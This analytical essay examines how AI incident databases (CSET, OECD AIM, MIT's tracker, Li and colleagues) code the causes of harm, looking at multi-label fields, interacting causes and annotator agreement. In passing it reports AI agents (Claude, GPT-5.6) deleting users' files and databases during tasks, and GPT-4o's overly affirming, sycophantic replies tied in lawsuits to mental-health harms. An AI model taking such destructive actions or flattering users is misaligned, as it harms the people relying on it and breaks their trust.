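A few other CSETv1 fields hold information that may help explain an incident. One is for abnormal or atypical operating conditions, but it is "most often blank", according to its definition. Another records whether the AI was interacting with another AI, such as when two autonomous vehicles crash into each other. Annotators also record the system's input data. They are supposed to include a type of input that the report doesn't name if it probably contributed to the harm. This requires a small causal judgement, but the entry looks the same as one that only describes the system.

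In the hospital example, the annotator could put the switched-off check under atypical conditions. The outdated table has no obvious place except a description or a notes field. Someone who searched the structured fields might conclude that unusual operating conditions alone caused the overdose.

Two remarks by Hoffmann and Frase suggest why the second edition has no cause field, though they don't explain the omission themselves. First, they deliberately don't define how the AI is involved, because a system can be linked to harm without failing. A person may use it to hurt someone or make a mistake while operating it, and even a system that works as intended can have harmful consequences. Specification, robustness and assurance don't describe such incidents well. Second, they note that developers rarely publish how they built their systems, so incident reports often lack technical details.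 The first edition's 22 unknown/unclear labels fit this explanation.

These are good reasons not to make annotators guess, but CSET could have kept an optional field for incidents with enough evidence. Without one, a detailed postmortem can only make a "yes" more certain in the CSETv1 record's coded causes.

CSET reported annotating nearly 300 incidents before the work ended in June 2024, but Paeth and colleagues counted only 214 with CSET harm classifications in AIID that September. The remaining annotations might not have completed peer review and been published, but neither source explains the difference. The published CSETv1 fields do not include technical causes, so researchers who want CSET's specification, robustness and assurance labels still have to use the first edition's 100 annotations.

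The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page shows that CSET instead used the causal question as part of its definition of AI harm. An incident meets the definition only if an entity experienced a harm event or issue that can be directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. The charts give totals for all annotated incidents and for those that meet this definition. For example, 43 incidents involved differential treatment by race, of which 37 met the definition. The other six may have lacked the causal link or another required element, so the charts don't show how the causal answer affected the totals.

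CSET's harm categories are still in use, although its annotation work has ended. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify AIID's reports, based ten of its thirteen harm categories on them. These categories describe the kind of damage an incident did, so reusing them does not continue CSET's labeling of technical causes.

### Six mechanisms of harm

In October 2025, CSET published Hoffmann's study of how AI incidents happen. It identifies six "mechanisms of harm", which cover much more than technical failure.

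| Mechanism | How the harm comes about |
|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build the system for a harmful purpose |
| AI misuse | Users turn the system to harm against its developers' intentions |
| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack makes the system behave harmfully or fail to act |
| AI failures | The system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased output |
| Failures of human oversight | People working with the system fail to catch or overrule its errors |
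| Integration harm | A working system has harmful side effects in the setting where people use it |

The first three mechanisms are intentional and the other three unintentional. Hoffmann derived them by looking for repeated patterns in the more than 200 incidents that CSET had already annotated. CSET had not selected these at random, and AIID had grown by over 50% since 2023, so she then tested the mechanisms on a random sample of 200 incidents from the database.

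AI failure was the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents (44.5%). Hoffmann calls it by far the dominant cause of harm. An incident could have several mechanisms, however, and some of the 89 also involved something besides AI failure.

The sample was drawn at random from AIID, but AIID itself depends on news coverage, and Hoffmann expects it to overrepresent attention-grabbing incidents and perhaps to underrepresent integration harm. She also treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary, so her finding that most incidents arise unintentionally is somewhat less striking. In another 48 incidents, she could not tell whether the harm came from design or misuse.

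The oversight category in Hoffmann's scheme fills a gap in GMF. In incident 72, GMF's labels covered the mistranslated Facebook post but not the police's failure to check the translation, while Hoffmann's scheme can record both.

One of Hoffmann's own examples has the same structure. A testing organisation used voice recognition to catch people who had sat an English test for someone else, and the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers then classified more than half of the flagged tests as invalid. The UK government cancelled thousands of visas because of these results. Hoffmann discusses the case under failures of human oversight, but the software was badly flawed too. Better software would have flagged fewer people, and more sceptical reviewers would have rejected many of the flags.

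The scheme is less helpful when both causes fall under the same mechanism. Hoffmann describes NarxCare, a tool that gives patients a risk score for opioid misuse. Many US states legally require doctors to consult the prescription monitoring program, and in some of them police can access the data without a warrant. Hoffmann attributes the doctors' loss of agency to the combination of surveillance and mandatory use. Doctors rely heavily on the scores because they are afraid of losing their licences, and some patients with a real need struggle to get their medication. Both causes come under "failures of human oversight", so coding the case by mechanism would give them a single label.

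The mechanisms have a similar problem with causes in training. Hoffmann bases them on the "chain of harm", which she defines as the events between an AI system's deployment and the harm. If two training changes together made a language model fail, both would come before that chain, and the incident would simply count as an AI failure.

Hoffmann writes that several mechanisms can be active at once. For example, attacks often enable misuse, and poor model performance can coincide with a failure of oversight. The study's chart gives only a total for each separately labeled mechanism, so it does not show how often either combination occurred in the sample.

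Suppose, for illustration, that human oversight failed in 60 of the 200 incidents. The 89 incidents with AI failures could include all 60 of these or none. If they include all 60, better review might have prevented up to 60 of the AI failures from doing harm. If they include none, reviewers either did their job in the incidents with AI failures or had no role in them, so better review would have to help in some other way.

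Hoffmann argues that different mechanisms need different remedies, so it matters which ones occur together. When two mechanisms were both necessary for an incident, a remedy for either could have prevented it, and an organisation could choose the cheaper one. Six mechanisms make only 15 possible pairs, so a table with the number of incidents for each pair would fit on half a page. The annotations behind the chart should already contain the numbers.

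## Finding causes in the OECD monitor

AIM has no field for causes, but each entry includes a paragraph on why the event counts as an incident or a hazard. That paragraph often makes a causal claim, for example that an AI system's malfunction directly led to the harm. A language model writes these paragraphs from news coverage, so how reliable the claims are depends on which articles the model had and when it had them.

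### From news article to entry

The OECD describes a process that runs daily:

1. Collection: Event Registry, a platform that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into one event. AIM retrieves the events that carry an AI-related tag, such as "generative AI" or "self-driving car".
2. Classifying the event: a small language model (GPT-4o mini) filters out events that seem irrelevant, using only Event Registry's summary. A larger one (GPT-4o) sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
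3. Classifying the articles: the same models classify each article by its content, and the most common answer wins. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard even if step 2 made it an incident.
4. Description: another model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and the other fields from three articles by different outlets. AIM chooses the articles by how highly each outlet ranks in its country.
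5. Grouping: AIM finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

None of these steps includes a human check, and the OECD states that it does not independently verify information from third parties. The number of entries helps to explain why. The methodology page gives two figures for AIM's daily output, around 10 entries and an average of 30. The higher figure looks right for late 2026, because the OECD's *AIM* page listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards when its newest entry was from 10 November and about 19,533 when the newest was from 1 December, a rise of about 28 a day. GMF's annotators needed 20 to 30 minutes for an incident with new labels. At that rate, 30 entries would take 10 to 15 hours of expert work every day.

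The choice of articles in step 4 makes causes harder to find. An outlet's rank reflects its popularity, so three national newspapers that don't explain the technical fault can displace a trade journal that does.

Timing is a bigger problem, because AIM collects articles for four days after an event and writes the summary when it adds the entry. In the hospital example, the vendor's postmortem comes out months after the overdose. AIID's editors would add it to the existing record, but the OECD says later articles are likely to become a separate event in AIM. The original entry would keep any explanation journalists had in the first week.

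The published description also seems to be out of date. Recent entries include reasons for not classifying an event as "Complementary Information" (an update on a past incident) or "Beneficial Use", but the methodology page does not mention either category. The classification has evidently changed since the OECD wrote the page, and the models may have changed too. Researchers comparing entries from different years should allow for this, and for the older machine-learning methods that AIM used before November 2024. The OECD is re-annotating the entries from that period.

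### What an entry contains

An entry has a title, date, country, summary, list of articles and up to eight coded fields. Two entries about similar failures show what the coded fields contain. In one, Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes during a routine editing task. The other, the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), covers reports from several developers.

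| Field | Claude entry | GPT-5.6 entry |
|---|---|---|
| AI principles | Robustness & digital security; Safety | Safety; Privacy & data governance |
| Industries | Education and training | IT infrastructure and hosting |
| Affected stakeholders | Consumers | Consumers; Business |
| Harm types | Economic/Property | Economic/Property |
| Severity | (absent) | AI incident |
| Business function | (absent) | (absent) |
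| Autonomy level | Low-action autonomy (human-in-the-loop) | (absent) |
| AI system task | Interaction support/chatbots; Content generation | Content generation |

None of these fields records a cause. In AIM, "Robustness & digital security" is the name of an OECD principle that the event bears on, though it can be mistaken for a cause because CSETv0 used "robustness" for a kind of technical failure. Only one of the two file deletions has this label. An entry about fraudsters in Turkey also has it, even though their AI worked as they intended when they used it to imitate the messaging style of people whose accounts they had hacked.

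An entry's paragraph of reasoning can mention more than one possible cause. In the Claude entry, it attributes the deletion of notes to a malfunction, but it also mentions the risk of giving AI systems broad access to files. Claude could not have deleted the notes without access to them, so the malfunction and the access may both have been necessary. In the GPT-5.6 entry, the paragraph attributes the losses to "malfunction and misalignment in interpreting user instructions and permissions". This seems to name two causes, but the entry gives no evidence for either, and its summary doesn't mention them.

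The reasoning can also leave out a cause. One entry concerns a 16-year-old in Sydney who planned a terror attack. According to its summary, TikTok's algorithm had exposed him to extremist content, and he then used ChatGPT to plan the attack. The reasoning discusses only ChatGPT. The task field lists both recommender systems and content generation, but these labels alone don't show that one system may have helped to radicalise him and the other helped him prepare.

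### What "directly or indirectly" lets in

AIM's definition of an incident comes from *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). It covers any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Near misses are hazards, so if the nurse had noticed the double dose in time, the case would belong in AIM as a hazard.

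Perset and Aranda's clarifications widen the range of causes. Development can do harm before anyone deploys the system, for instance when training infringes copyright. Use includes misuse and uses the developer never intended. Harm can also come from two AI systems interacting, and small incidents can add up to a serious one.

They do not define "directly" or "indirectly", however. The definition has no explicit but-for test like the one AIID's editors use, and it does not require a direct and clear link, as CSET does. A CSET annotator might give only a "maybe" to the hospital case in which an odd dose format led engineers to switch off the check, but an indirect link is enough under the OECD definition.

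The definition sets no limit on how indirect a link can be. AIM lists Norway's restrictions on new data centres as a hazard because AI systems are "involved indirectly" through their demand for energy. AIM also uses the word "directly" loosely. Another entry covers the airline Qantas, which is set to cut 850 jobs as it outsources work to Accenture in India and adopts more AI. The entry says that AI use has "directly led to" a violation of labour rights, but it doesn't include the information needed to tell whether outsourcing would have eliminated the same jobs without AI or was feasible only because of AI.

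Many of the reasoning paragraphs also describe the AI system's role as "pivotal", which the definition does not require. The models may be following an unpublished instruction to look for a pivotal role, or they may have added this condition without one. Either way, AIM could be excluding some events that fit the OECD's definition but in which an AI system was one modest cause among several.

### The common reporting framework

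The OECD has designed a form that covers causes better than AIM's entries do. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selects 29 criteria from 88 candidates drawn from four sources, including AIID and AIM. Ten of the 29 appear in at least three of the sources, and the other 19 add details.

Seven criteria are mandatory: the title, the description, how the AI system relates to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and harm type. The criteria below are the most relevant to causes.

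| Criterion | Answer format | What it can add about causes |
|---|---|---|
| How the AI system relates to the incident (mandatory) | Several choices, with free text | The system's part in the event |
| Unintended or wrongful use | Checkbox, with short text | Misuse by people |
| Link to training data | Checkbox, with short text | A fault in the data |
| Link to the AI model | Checkbox, with short text | A fault in the model |
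| Interaction of multiple AI systems | Checkbox, with short text | Systems that affected one another |
| Task of the system | Several choices | Context only |
| Maximum autonomy level | One choice | How much control people had |
| Actions taken | Several choices, with free text | What the fix changed |
| Steps to reproduce | Free text | A way to test suspected causes |

The steps to reproduce are an optional criterion, but they could be the most valuable of these for finding interacting causes. They could let people outside the company run the tests required for the interaction contrast.

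No list of answers includes "unknown". The question of how the system relates to the incident is mandatory, so a submitter who does not know can at best write "unknown" under "other". The checkboxes do not offer this option. If the training data checkbox is empty, the submitter may have ruled the data out, may not know, or may have skipped the question.

For the mandatory question on the system's role, Perset and colleagues offer six categories besides "other", and they invite submitters to select all that apply. They count three of them as direct involvement:

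- Direct cause: the system is the primary reason for the incident, because of a malfunction or a wrong output.
- Contributing factor: the system played a supporting or secondary role.
- Failure to act: the system missed a problem that it should have handled.

The other three are indirect:

- Overreliance and intentional misuse: people trust the system too much or use it to do harm.
- Human error: developers, operators or users make a mistake.
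- Failure to comply with legal frameworks: the system works as intended but breaks the law.

The hospital overdose shows how these categories apply when two faults were both necessary. The assistant gave a wrong dose, which suggests "direct cause". The outdated table in its training data is a developer's error, and switching off the check is an operator's error, so both faults come under "human error". The submitter should also tick the box for training data. The outdated table then accounts for three marks (direct cause, human error, training data), while the switched-off check accounts only for the "human error" mark they share. The number of marks therefore doesn't indicate the number of causes. The submitter can describe the two faults separately in the free text.

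The overdose also counts as both direct and indirect under this scheme, depending on whether one looks at the wrong output or the mistake that led to it. Choosing between "direct cause" and "contributing factor" requires ranking the faults, which the facts may not support. Both faults were necessary, so neither was primary. One country's authority could choose "direct cause" and another's "contributing factor" for the same overdose, and their totals would then differ only because of the coding.

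The checkbox for interaction is for two or more AI systems that affect one another, not for two causes within one system. A developer who found that two training changes had combined to make a model fail would have to explain this in the short text next to "training data" or "AI model".

In May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of a different framework (IT-Online, *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, 2026). Companies use it to report on their own AI practices, and it does not revise the 29 incident criteria.

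### Which criteria AIM uses

Perset and colleagues wanted AIM to tag incidents reported in the media with the framework's criteria. AIM does this for criteria that describe the event, such as harm type, affected stakeholders, industry and task. Its live entries have no fields for the system's relation to the incident, wrongful use, training data, the model or the interaction of several systems. The reasoning paragraph covers some of these, but only in prose and only to justify the classification.

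People who know more about an incident than the newspapers cannot yet add what they know. In September 2025 the OECD described an open submission process, based on the framework, as "currently being developed", and the wording was the same in late 2026. The OECD also plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. These could considerably improve the evidence on causes, since a court often has to decide what caused a harm and can demand documents that a journalist never sees.

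The omission of causes makes sense because the OECD wants governments with different laws to be able to compare incidents and learn from each other's. Harm type, country and industry suit that purpose, because news articles in any country usually report them. Few articles report what was in a model's training data, so if a language model had to fill in such a field from three articles, its answers would mostly be guesses. Perset and colleagues suggest that additional guidelines could cover causes, for use with "specific actors with privileged access". This is reasonable, since developers have information about their systems that the public lacks.

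AIM's data already supports work that does not require knowing the causes of incidents. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media coverage into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks how attention to each changes. But a policymaker who sees more incidents under one theme also needs to know what to change. The OECD's post *From deepfake scams to biased AI* argues that understanding the origins of incidents gives policymakers a better chance of devising effective responses.

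### An entry on GPT-4o

The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) shows how much a reader can learn from an entry about why an event happened. According to its summary, OpenAI is retiring the chatbot model GPT-4o after eight lawsuits alleging that its overly affirming responses contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The coded fields list the harm types as psychological and physical (death), the affected stakeholders as consumers, and the task as chatbots.

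The entry identifies the behaviour the plaintiffs blame and records that users had become emotionally dependent on the model. This gives an investigator a useful start, because it points to the model's tone rather than, say, false medical information. But the entry does not explain why GPT-4o was so affirming, and it contains nothing about the model's training.

The entry's causal claim also becomes stronger between the summary and the reasoning. In the summary, the lawsuits are "alleging" that the responses contributed to the harm, but in the reasoning the responses "have directly contributed to these harms". Nothing in the entry justifies the change, and a coder who relied on the reasoning would record an allegation as a finding.

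The entry also covers eight lawsuits at once, because AIM starts from news events and the event here was the model's retirement. Emotional dependence might have been necessary for the harm in one case and absent in another, and a safeguard might have failed in a third. A single set of fields cannot record such differences between cases, so anyone coding causes would need to open the articles, find the separate complaints and code each case on its own.

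Even then, the complaints may not explain the model's behaviour. Nine months before the entry, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of one overly agreeable GPT-4o update. The entry does not mention this account. Before using it to code any of the eight cases, an annotator would have to check that the person harmed had been using the updated version.

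## Choosing between one cause and several labels

Anyone who adds a cause field to an incident record has to decide whether it will accept one value or several. Suppose a field for hospital overdoses lists three possible causes: the training data, the software around the model, and the nurse's review of the dose. A single-choice field can distinguish three cases, while a multi-label field can distinguish seven, because it can also record the three pairs and all three causes together. With n causes the numbers are n and 2ⁿ − 1, so a list of 14 causes allows 14 single answers or 16,383 combinations.

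When a field allows only one answer, an annotator could choose "training data" for four of the seven combinations, and a reader can't tell which one applies. A multi-label field identifies the combination, but the set {training data, software} still doesn't show how the two faults were related.

### One answer each for who, why and when

The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository allows only one value in each field. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) wrote it for *The AI Risk Repository* to sort risks they had collected from 65 documents. The entity field records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, the intent field records whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and the timing field records whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Each field also has the value "other".

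Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, built a tool that uses a language model to apply these fields to incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID), which displays the results for 988 of them. The last column of the table gives the share of risks that Slattery and colleagues labeled "other" when they coded the risks in their documents by hand.

| Field | AIID incidents | "Other", incidents | "Other", risks in documents |
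|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699, human 281, other 8 | 0.8% | 20% |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 | 1.2% | 31% |
| Timing | Post-deployment 958, pre-deployment 22, other 8 | 0.8% | 25% |

In the hospital case, the assistant produced the wrong dose, which suggests "AI" as the entity. But the definition of "human" includes choosing poor training data, so the outdated table suggests the developers, and the switched-off check suggests whoever switched it off. Timing is also hard to label, because the table entered the model before deployment and someone switched off the check afterwards. Only intent is straightforward, since nobody expected an overdose.

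The three fields can also describe different causes. If an annotator picks "AI" because of the wrong dose and "pre-deployment" because of the table, the record describes an AI system doing something harmful before its release, which didn't happen.

Slattery and colleagues entered "other" when a risk fitted more than one value, for example both before and after deployment. An annotator following that rule would code the overdose as "other". However, the entity field is defined as the main cause, and an annotator following that definition would choose "AI" or "human". "Other" also covers ambiguous risks, unspecified ones and those that neither a human nor an AI caused, so a reader learns even less from it than from a label that names only one of two causes.

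The classifier hardly ever used "other". Part of the gap between the last two columns is to be expected, because a risk in a paper can be as general as the energy use of generative models, while an incident report usually describes who did what. Still, eight incidents is implausibly few for all the cases where a person and a system both contributed, so the classifier must usually have picked one of them.

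News coverage may influence that choice. In the version that the AI Incident Database described in April 2025, one call to the model read the full reports, summarised them and assigned the causal labels, so a journalist's opinion about who was to blame could affect the entity field. A separate call rated the severity of the harm, and Mylius kept the reports' commentary out of that call because the commentary had contributed to misclassifications. The tool stores a short justification for each decision, which is the first place to look for a cause that was not chosen.

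Causes in training are the most likely to go unrecorded. People usually suffer harm after deployment, and a classifier that codes the moment of harm will label the incident "post-deployment" whatever happened during training. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the AI Incident Tracker, reports that only 2% of incidents in its current data are pre-deployment, but that figure is poor evidence that training causes are rare.

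Trends need similar care because, in a single-choice field, one share can rise only if another falls. For example, two years might each have 100 incidents, all involving a system that made an error and a user who failed to check it. If the classifier picks the system in the first year and the user in the second, the human share goes from 0% to 100% although nothing about the incidents has changed. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents attributed to humans rather than AI rose every year from 2021 to 2025. That rise is probably better explained by fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, whose share also grew each year, but the totals can't show whether system faults became rarer.

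### What single choice makes easier

The best argument for single choice is that the totals add up. The counts in each MIT field sum to 988, so anyone can calculate percentages and compare them across years. CSETv0's 118 cause labels can only be used to calculate a range for the number of incidents with several known factors. Slattery and colleagues also list overlapping categories among the weaknesses of earlier AI risk taxonomies.

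The instructions are simpler too. An annotator who only has to name the main cause doesn't need to decide how small a contribution can be and still count. With a multi-label field, one annotator may stop after the obvious cause while another ticks every cause mentioned in the reports. Having fewer possible answers also makes agreement more likely. Two annotators guessing at random will agree one time in three with three values, but only one time in seven with seven combinations.

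These advantages shrink when causes combine. The instruction "choose the main cause" is no longer simple when both faults were necessary, because it gives the annotator no basis for choosing between them. Adding a convention such as "choose the human whenever a person could have prevented the harm" would raise agreement among annotators, but the records would still omit the other fault.

A designer can also get totals that add up without limiting each incident to one cause. The seven combinations are mutually exclusive, so a table with one row per combination sums to the number of incidents. With 14 causes the full table would be very long, but most rows would be empty and a publisher could leave them out.

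The MIT tracker uses both designs. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* notes that an incident can have several types of harm, so the counts overlap. The view of individual incidents also includes what the Initiative calls "a list of possible causes identified by the model". Someone studying one incident may find a second cause there, but the tracker's published trends in entity, intent and timing come from the single-choice fields.

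### Several failure modes for 499 incidents

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) recorded causes in a multi-label field. They combined AIID with AIAAIC, another repository of manually reviewed incidents, and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They left out AIM because it is automatic and defines incidents more broadly.

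For each incident, they recorded the type of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms and every applicable failure mode. If an incident had more than two harms, they kept the two most severe, so the harm counts omit some harms by design. A failure mode is a way in which a system, its makers or users, or the surrounding society causes risk or harm. The 14 on their list range from hallucination, in which a system presents false claims as facts, to malicious use.

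Two of the researchers trained together on a random 10% of the incidents, coded the rest independently and met periodically to settle every disagreement. They don't report how often they disagreed before these discussions, so a reader can't tell which failure modes were hard to apply.

| Failure mode | Incidents | Share of 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | 40% |
| Problematic data collection and use | 86 | 17% |
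| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | 16% |
| Hallucination | 56 | 11% |
| Failure to comply with contextual norms | 36 | 7% |
| Poor quality training data | 25 | 5% |
| Improper use | 23 | 5% |

Failures in how people used the systems appear in 301 incidents, or 60%. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. Harm to autonomy was the most common category, with 178 incidents. It includes impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness. Li and colleagues note that, besides the usual bias towards newsworthy incidents, companies have little reason to publicise failures they find during development.

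The counts for all 14 failure modes add up to 557 labels for 499 incidents. If every incident has at least one label, at most 58 incidents (12%) have more than one. The average is 1.12 labels per incident, compared with 3.78 failure causes in the GMF pilot. Generative AI incidents may have simpler causes, but the coding instructions probably explain much of the difference. Coders could tick all that applied, but Li and colleagues define a failure mode as the issue that "most proximally" contributed to the harm, and a coder looking for the nearest cause will often stop at one.

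The failure modes fall into four groups (design, development and evaluation, release, and use), whose totals add up to 540. If these totals count each incident once per group, 41 of the 58 extra labels link an incident to another group, and the other 17 are second labels within the same group. A single-choice field for the four groups would have lost those 41 links, which matter because different people are often responsible for the remedies.

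For example, lawyers and other litigants submitted court filings containing information that an AI system had made up. Li and colleagues coded these cases as hallucination and also as improper use, because the users had not verified the output. They judged that both failures were necessary for the harm. The MIT entity field would have required coders to choose the AI, the user, or "other".

Li and colleagues conclude that preventing just one of several failures might have prevented the harm, and they recommend teaching the public what these systems can't do. One Canadian lawyer who cited invented cases said she hadn't realised that ChatGPT could hallucinate. The recommendation makes sense when, as in the court filings, both failures were necessary for the harm.

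Li and colleagues know this from reading the cases, not from the labels. They mention several common combinations of failure modes but don't give the number of incidents for each pair, though anyone can count them in the coded dataset they published. They also describe their analysis as "strictly correlative". In an earlier preprint, they wrote that use-related issues caused most of the incidents, but in the published version they say only that most incidents are associated with such failures.

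### Labels that occur together without interacting

Even a full table of pairs would not show which causes interact. In an invented example, two countries each have 1,000 hospitals with a dosing assistant, which can have fault A, fault B, both or neither. A hospital whose assistant has neither fault never has an overdose.

| | Country 1: hospitals | Overdose rate | Incidents | Country 2: hospitals | Overdose rate | Incidents |
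|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 400 | 0% | 0 | 80 | 0% | 0 |
| A only | 100 | 10% | 10 | 450 | 10% | 45 |
| B only | 100 | 10% | 10 | 450 | 10% | 45 |
| Both | 400 | 20% | 80 | 20 | 50% | 10 |

Each country reports 100 incidents, and annotators tick every fault they find. In country 1, 80 of the 100 incidents have both labels, but the interaction contrast is 20 − 10 − 10 + 0 = 0. The labels appear together because the faults tend to occur in the same hospitals, perhaps because one careless supplier is responsible for both. In country 2, the combination is rare but very dangerous. Only 10 incidents have both labels, and the contrast is 50 − 10 − 10 + 0 = 30 points.

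Comparing the overlap with chance doesn't solve the problem. In country 2, each label appears on 55 of the 100 incidents, so two unrelated labels would coincide on about 30, but these coincide on only 10. A researcher with only the incident records might conclude that A and B are barely related, or even that one protects against the other, when they do far more harm together than separately.

An incident database leaves out the hospitals where nothing went wrong. It can provide the "incidents" columns but not the number of hospitals with each combination of faults, so the researcher can't calculate rates to compare. A frequent pair of labels is still worth investigating, either by reading the incidents, as Li and colleagues did with the court filings, or by finding out how common the combination is among systems that haven't failed.

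### How well annotators agree on causes

All these counts depend on whether another annotator would have chosen the same labels. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that tested this for the single-choice fields. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on 10 incidents and classified them independently, so each made 30 causal ratings. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on consensus labels. Eight language models also classified the same incidents.

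For causes, the pilot measured agreement by exact match, the percentage of ratings on which two raters chose the same value. Every model matched the consensus more often than the two reviewers had matched each other. The causal taxonomy was the easiest of the five the pilot tested, but the reviewers reached only "fair" agreement on the severity of harm.

This is encouraging but less impressive than it sounds, partly because exact match doesn't correct for chance agreement. Based on AIID's totals, a program that always answered "AI, unintentional, post-deployment" would match (699 + 560 + 958) / (3 × 988), or 75%, of the existing labels. The figure could be different for the pilot's 10 incidents, which were not a random sample. Still, a score for causal labels means little without the score such a program would get on the same incidents.

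The comparison with the reviewers also favours the models. Suppose the reviewers agreed on 24 of the 30 ratings, and the consensus adopted one reviewer's answer on the other six. On average, each reviewer would then match the consensus on 27 ratings. A model that matched it on 26 would beat the baseline of 24 but do worse than the average reviewer.

Reviewers and models had to choose one value per field, so the pilot can't show whether any of them identified a second cause. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that future models could score the relevance of every category instead of picking one. It also plans a larger study, and its *How is AI harming us?* reports that a systematic validation of the tracker is not yet complete.

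Agreement is harder to define when annotators can choose several labels. Suppose one annotator chooses {training data, software} and another chooses only {training data}. By exact match, they disagree completely. A common alternative is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that both chose by the number that at least one chose. Here it is 1/2, because they share one of the two labels chosen.

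Another approach treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question. This shows which labels annotators disagree on, but raw percentage agreement can greatly overstate their consistency because most labels don't apply to most incidents. Suppose two annotators each tick "improper use" on 10 of 100 incidents, and only five of those incidents are the same. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither ticked, so their raw agreement is 90%, even though each ticked the label on only half of the incidents the other did.

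Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement here is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha can make a similar correction for whole sets of labels. One version defines the distance between two sets as 1 minus their Jaccard index. Alpha is then 1 minus the ratio of the average distance between annotators on the same incident to the average distance expected by chance. If these averages are 0.3 and 0.75, alpha is 1 − 0.3/0.75 = 0.6.

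A good overall agreement score can hide disagreement about the incidents in which causes might have interacted. Suppose two annotators code 100 incidents and choose the same single label for 80 of them. On the other 20, one annotator ticks two causes and the other ticks only the first. Their average Jaccard index is (80 × 1 + 20 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.9, even though one annotator found 20 incidents with two causes and the other found none. Projects studying combinations of causes should therefore also report agreement separately for the incidents in which at least one annotator ticked more than one cause.

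## Marking confidence and entering "unknown"

Suppose the reports on the hospital overdose establish that the dosing table was outdated, and a nurse says she thinks somebody had switched off the software's check. An annotator who can only tick a cause or leave it out has to either overstate the nurse's suspicion or discard it. Most taxonomies therefore offer a third option, such as marking confidence or entering a value like "unknown". These options record the doubt, but often not the reason for it.

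### Four reasons for not knowing a cause

"Unknown" can cover at least four situations. In the hospital case, an annotator might not know whether the check was on because the fact is:

- Not reported: the vendor's logs show whether the check was on, but the vendor hasn't published them.
- Not determinable: the logs no longer exist and nobody remembers.
- Disputed: the vendor says the hospital switched off the check, and the hospital says it never touched it.
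- Not applicable: the hospital bought a version of the assistant that never had a check.

An unreported fact is worth requesting, and worth looking for again when a postmortem appears. Further searching is pointless when nobody can determine the answer. If accounts conflict, the annotator should record both and who gave them. If a question doesn't apply to an incident, that incident should not count towards the question's total.

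*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives a good example of an unreported fact. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and fuller information could show whether the raters' instructions biased the training. A developer could check its own instructions, but someone coding from news articles cannot. Outsiders often can't tell whether the evidence still exists, and in that case "not reported" is the safer entry because it keeps the question open.

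### How CSET's annotators recorded doubt

For 22 incidents, annotators entered "unknown/unclear" in CSETv0's field for technical causes. The field's definition explains the three kinds of failure but not this value, so annotators could have chosen it in any of the four situations.

Other fields on the same AI Incident Database page treat missing evidence differently. Annotators marked intent as "unclear" if the evidence was contradictory or too thin, so the same value covers both disputed and unreported facts. They marked deaths as "false" if there was no evidence that anyone had died. The totals for deaths are 92 false, 8 true and none unclear.

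The rule for deaths is reasonable because journalists rarely leave out a death, but it would work badly for causes. Few articles mention training data, so an annotator who entered "false" whenever an article didn't mention it would rule it out as a cause in nearly every incident. MIT's incident tracker has a similar rule for harm, where the level "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated.

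In CSETv1, annotators can answer "maybe" to many of the yes-or-no questions, but what the answer means depends on the question.

| Question | When to answer "maybe" |
|---|---|
| Did the incident occur in the entertainment industry? | The annotator cannot determine the sector |
| Did anyone deploy the system or sell it to users? | There is too little information, or the use is unclear |
| Does the incident involve an AI system? | It is hard to tell AI from ordinary automation |
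| Can the technology be directly and clearly linked to the harm? | The link is unclear |

An annotator could know everything about a piece of software and still answer "maybe" to whether it is AI, because the doubt is about the definition of AI. Doubt on the causal question could come from missing facts, conflicting accounts or an indirect chain of events.

Annotators can also record doubt elsewhere on the form. According to the AI Incident Database, they should mark "unsure" when accounts of discrimination conflict, enter "unclear" when they lack information about the AI's methods, and record nothing when they remain unsure about its input data. The most useful instruction requires annotators who select "unclear" for the level of harm, or leave it blank, to explain why briefly. Requiring the same explanation for the causal question would take one sentence per incident and distinguish the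 four situations.

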